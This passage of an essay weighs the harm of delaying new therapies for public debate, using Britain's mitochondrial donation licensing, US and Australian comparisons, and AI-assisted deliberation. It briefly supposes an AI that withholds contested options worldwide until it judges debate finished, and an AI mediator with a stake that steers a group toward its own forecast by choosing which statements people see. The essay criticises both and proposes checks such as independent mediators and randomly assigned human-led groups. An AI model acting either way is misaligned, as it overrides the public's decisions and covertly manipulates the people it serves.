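A lawyer quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the HFEA has approved a licence application* called the 2017 licence the end of "a remarkable 13 year journey". The public debate took just over three of those years, from January 2012 to the vote in February 2015, though an objector might blame moral caution for all 13. The scientific reviews began about a year before the debate and ended 21 months after the vote. Because the debate ran alongside these reviews, it added little or nothing to the time patients spent waiting for the science.

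This assumes that the unsettled law did not slow the research. Firm permission in 2012 might have attracted more money and more women willing to donate eggs. A less cautious clinic might also have started sooner. In 2016, a clinic abroad used the technique to help a mother who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease have a healthy baby. But that clinic disagreed with the British panel about how much evidence was enough, which is also the disagreement in the debate over drug lag.

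The number of families affected depends heavily on who is counted. Newcastle University's *Two and a half thousand women could benefit from mitochondrial donation* estimated 152 births a year among British women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. The Department of Health expected the treatment to help 10 to 20 families a year at first and about 80 eventually, but by July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, about five a year since the first approvals. The table multiplies each figure by the three years of debate, as if the debate had delayed treatment by its full length.

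| What is counted | Per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Births to women at risk | 152 | 456 |
| Families helped, by the official forecast | 10–20 | 30–60 |
| Patients the HFEA approved | about 5 | about 14 |
| Babies after mitochondrial donation | about 1 | about 3 |

Even the last row overstates the harm the debate caused, because the science took longer than the debate. The delay most plausibly due to the moral question is the roughly 14 months between the panel's final report and the first approvals. Parliament had required the HFEA to approve each patient individually, partly to reassure the public. If that requirement caused the whole 14 months, it delayed treatment for about six families at the later rate of approvals, or 12 to 23 by the official forecast. Preparing the clinic would have taken some of that time anyway.

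For most of these families a delay postponed a child rather than preventing one, but fertility declines with age. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the treatment's safety, cites American figures for 2024 in which 26 percent of IVF patients aged 35 to 37 had a baby after their first embryo transfer, against 8 percent of those aged 41 or 42. A woman of 36 who waited six years could lose her chance altogether. But a biologist in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on the use of mitochondrial donation* pointed out that women who want to avoid passing on the disease can use a donor's egg. Embryo testing also helps some of them, and in Newcastle's programme it led to 13 births, more than mitochondrial donation did.

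The results since then are encouraging, but only eight babies have been born. All were healthy at birth, and five had no detectable trace of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, up to 20 percent of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, which McFarland and colleagues consider too little to cause disease. One child developed an irregular heartbeat, which doctors treated, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself. Nobody can yet tell whether the technique contributed to either condition.

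An AI asked in 2012 to predict the verdict might well have forecast that Britain would accept the treatment. Parliament did accept it, but the regulations restricted it to serious disease, required case-by-case approval, and let the resulting children learn only facts that would not identify the donor. Respondents to the 2014 consultation were evenly divided on that last condition. An AI acting on the forecast would have had to settle all these conditions itself.

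### The United States and Australia

An expert ethical review in the United States reached a similar conclusion. The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine for advice, and BioCentury's *IOM addresses mitochondrial replacement therapy* reports that the Institute endorsed clinical use under strict conditions. By then Congress had already stopped the process. According to the FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*, annual spending laws since December 2015 have forbidden the agency to accept applications for clinical research on the technique.

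In 2019 the chairman of a House subcommittee removed the ban from a spending bill, then agreed to restore it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for the subject considered it. Another member, Nita Lowey, called the ban "a blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (2026) that the 2027 bill also contains the ban.

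Newcastle University puts births to American women at risk at 778 a year, about five times the British figure. If American clinics had treated patients at the British rate since early 2018, they would have had roughly 200 patients and fewer than 50 births by now, compared with about 6,700 births to women at risk over the same period. A richer private market might have moved faster, but the FDA might also have refused a trial on safety grounds. The ban has some legitimacy because an elected legislature passed it, but Congress has renewed a temporary measure for more than ten years without the full debate it was supposed to await.

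Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Australia held three years of public consultation before Parliament legalised the technique in 2022. But the law requires separate licences for laboratory training, trial preparation and the trial itself. Monash University now expects the first patients in the second half of 2027 (*Progress*), more than five years after the vote and ten years after Newcastle's licence. About 60 Australian babies a year go on to develop disabling mitochondrial disease. The Mito Foundation, a patient group, says the licensing has been slower than anyone hoped. In both Britain and Australia, public debate took about three years, and patients waited at least as long again after the vote.

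### The long reflection

Some philosophers want far longer deliberation about choices that would permanently determine everyone's future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". Once humanity was reasonably safe from extinction, it would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking steps such as settling other star systems.

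The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*, that such a pause would cause great losses and entrench whoever controlled it. Some authority would need enormous power to keep everybody on Earth from taking a forbidden step, and it might never agree that the reflection was over.

Ord's proposal would reduce the harm of delay, because people would only need to be confident enough of the general direction before each irreversible step, rather than finish reflecting before doing anything. Ordinary medicine could continue meanwhile. By the arithmetic of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, even a delay of a few centuries is a negligible part of the time available. But the delay would still harm people dying of diseases that only a forbidden technology could cure.

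Hanson's point about control is harder to answer, and MacAskill concedes part of it. He recognises the paradox that people must lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in their values more thoroughly. His defenders can reply that if people do nothing, the first group to settle space or build an all-powerful AI would decide for everyone else. That is a good reason for some restraint, but not for trusting one authority to impose all of it. A single AI that withheld every contested option worldwide until it judged the debate complete would be an authority of the kind Hanson fears. Short waits that each cover one option and have a known end carry much less of this danger.

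### Debating before the option exists

The surest way to shorten the wait is to start deliberating earlier. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics traces public discussion of mitochondrial replacement back to at least 2000, and Parliament created the power to allow it seven years before using it. If the public has decided by the time a therapy is ready, waiting for that decision no longer delays anything, so premise 2 of the costs of delay objection fails.

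People can only debate in advance what they can foresee, and an AI might invent a therapy that nobody had imagined and have it ready the same week. Citizens would also spend time on options that never arrive, just as most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. And they may judge a vague prospect differently from a real treatment with known patients. Legislatures can reduce the first two problems by deciding about a class of options, as Parliament did in 2008 for techniques against serious mitochondrial disease. An AI could help by telling the public which options it expected to have within a few years. It could also use its predictions of the public's verdicts to identify which options were likely to divide people and needed debate soonest.

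Running the debate alongside testing also weakens premise 2, and in Britain it removed nearly all of the wait. This worked because British law permitted licensed research on embryos but forbade their use in treatment. The American ban covers clinical research, so testing and debate cannot run together there. In the purest form of the objection, where the AI has nothing left to test, only starting the debate earlier or shortening it will help.

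### Deadlines

A deadline limits the harm in premise 2 by limiting how long the debate can last. Patients also know how long they must hold out. British ministers had no such deadline. A timetable might have shortened the eight months between their decision to draft regulations and the start of the consultation on them, and the seven months between the end of the consultation and the day they sent the regulations to Parliament.

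The outcome when a deadline passes without a decision matters more than the deadline's length. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not act in time. If a missed deadline means refusal instead, opponents can win by stalling. The American ban expires every year unless Congress renews it, and renewing a paragraph in a spending bill has proved easier than debating the subject. Officials may also skimp on the last stages of their work to meet a deadline, as Carpenter suspected the FDA's reviewers did. Requiring a legislature to hold a separate vote on the option by the deadline would prevent stalling, though members could still vote without thinking about it.

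### Releasing an option in stages

A society can also give some people access to an option while the debate continues. Early access reduces the loss in premise 2 and lets people learn more during the remaining wait, which counts against premise 4. Newcastle planned to treat at most 25 patients a year, so the first families got a treatment and their results gave everyone else evidence about it. Accelerated drug approval has a similar rationale.

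Staging works best if people can undo the first step. Only daughters pass on the mitochondria they receive through mitochondrial donation, so the Institute of Medicine recommended that early American studies transfer only male embryos. This would have confined any mistake to one generation, but it would also have left parents with about half as many embryos to use. For therapies that stop ageing or change society in other ways, there may be no similar way to limit a mistake.

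Choosing a different version of a therapy can sometimes satisfy people who think the original destroys a human life, but making the therapy opt-in does not. Moving the DNA before fertilisation, for example, does not use up a second embryo, so it avoids one of the objections to pronuclear transfer. Newcastle still used pronuclear transfer, and the scientific panel had not preferred either method.

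Releasing a therapy in one country first lets other countries learn from the results, but it is hard to keep the therapy there. 刘 reports that an investigation by the journal *Nature* found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling mitochondrial replacement as a treatment for infertility, a purpose Britain never authorised. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. The evidence for this use is poor. In a 2023 study, six of 25 women had babies, but there was no control group. Doctors fear that many children from such treatments will get no long-term follow-up. Without it, other countries will learn very little from these cases, and learning was the main reason for going step by step. An AI that supplied a therapy in one place could at least insist on follow-up, but it could not stop others from copying the therapy.

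### Compensating the people who wait

Paying patients for a delay weakens premise 4, because the healthy majority could no longer prolong a debate at no expense to itself. Taxpayers who had to compensate the sick for every month of delay would have a reason to finish, and their willingness to pay would give some idea of how much they valued making the decision themselves. The payments do not by themselves shorten the delay or make premise 2 false.

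Money is of little use to someone who dies before a decision is made, but help in kind can sometimes do better. A health service that makes women wait for mitochondrial donation could freeze their eggs while they are young, so that they don't lose their chance to use them if the decision is slow. It could also pay for donor eggs and embryo testing for those who would accept them. Patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment have no comparable alternative, so they have the best claim to an early exception of the kind Adam Askew's doctor wanted.

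### Can AI speed up the debate?

An AI that can forecast a debate might also help people have one. The best-known experiment is described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published in *Science*. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system returned the statement with the best combined predicted ranking, participants criticised it, and the system revised it.

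The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Groups that only exchanged opinions did not converge in this way, so reading other people's opinions does not by itself explain the rise. However, the human mediators were fellow participants, so the comparison does not show that the AI is better than a professional mediator.

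The study measured agreement, not how much sooner a society would reach a binding decision. The British timetable suggests that the saving would be modest. The public dialogue and the consultation on the draft took about nine of the 37 months between the ministers' request and the vote, so even instant discussion would have saved only about a quarter of the time. Preparing materials, analysing the answers, drafting regulations and finding time in Parliament took the rest. AI could speed up some of this paperwork. In the 2014 consultation, for example, officials had to go through 1,857 responses, of which 83 percent only stated support or opposition, many at the prompting of organised campaigns.

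In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them in about a month, according to Jigsaw, the Google unit that supplied software to sort the results. That is very quick for so many people, but they mostly voted on short statements without discussing them, and the result was not binding. Simulated citizens would be quicker still, but the ones that Jang and colleagues tested in 2026 reached the opposite conclusion from the real panel.

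Debate sped up by AI may also carry less authority. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation run by either AI or humans to 1,850 Germans. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. The respondents had not tried such a system, and people might like it more after using it. If they did not, using AI would save time but lose some of the legitimacy that the wait was meant to provide.

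### When the mediator has an interest in the result

An AI should not run the debate about the therapy if it has predicted acceptance or if its developer will profit from the therapy. It could make its own forecast come true without lying. If a group would endorse any of five statements, whoever picks the one the group sees has a large say in the outcome. High agreement at the end would not reveal this influence and might result from it.

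Language models can change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *DeliberationBench* is more reassuring, finding that when people discussed policies with current models, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of participants in real deliberative polls. But those models had no stake in the policies, so the result is little evidence of how a model with a stake would influence people.

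A public could guard against steering by using an AI mediator from an unconnected developer and publishing the drafts it rejected. It could also assign some groups at random to human facilitators. If 70 percent of the AI-mediated groups accepted the therapy but only 55 percent of the human-led groups did, the public could use the difference to estimate the AI's influence before anyone relied on the verdict. Both sets of groups could meet at the same time, so the check need not lengthen the wait.
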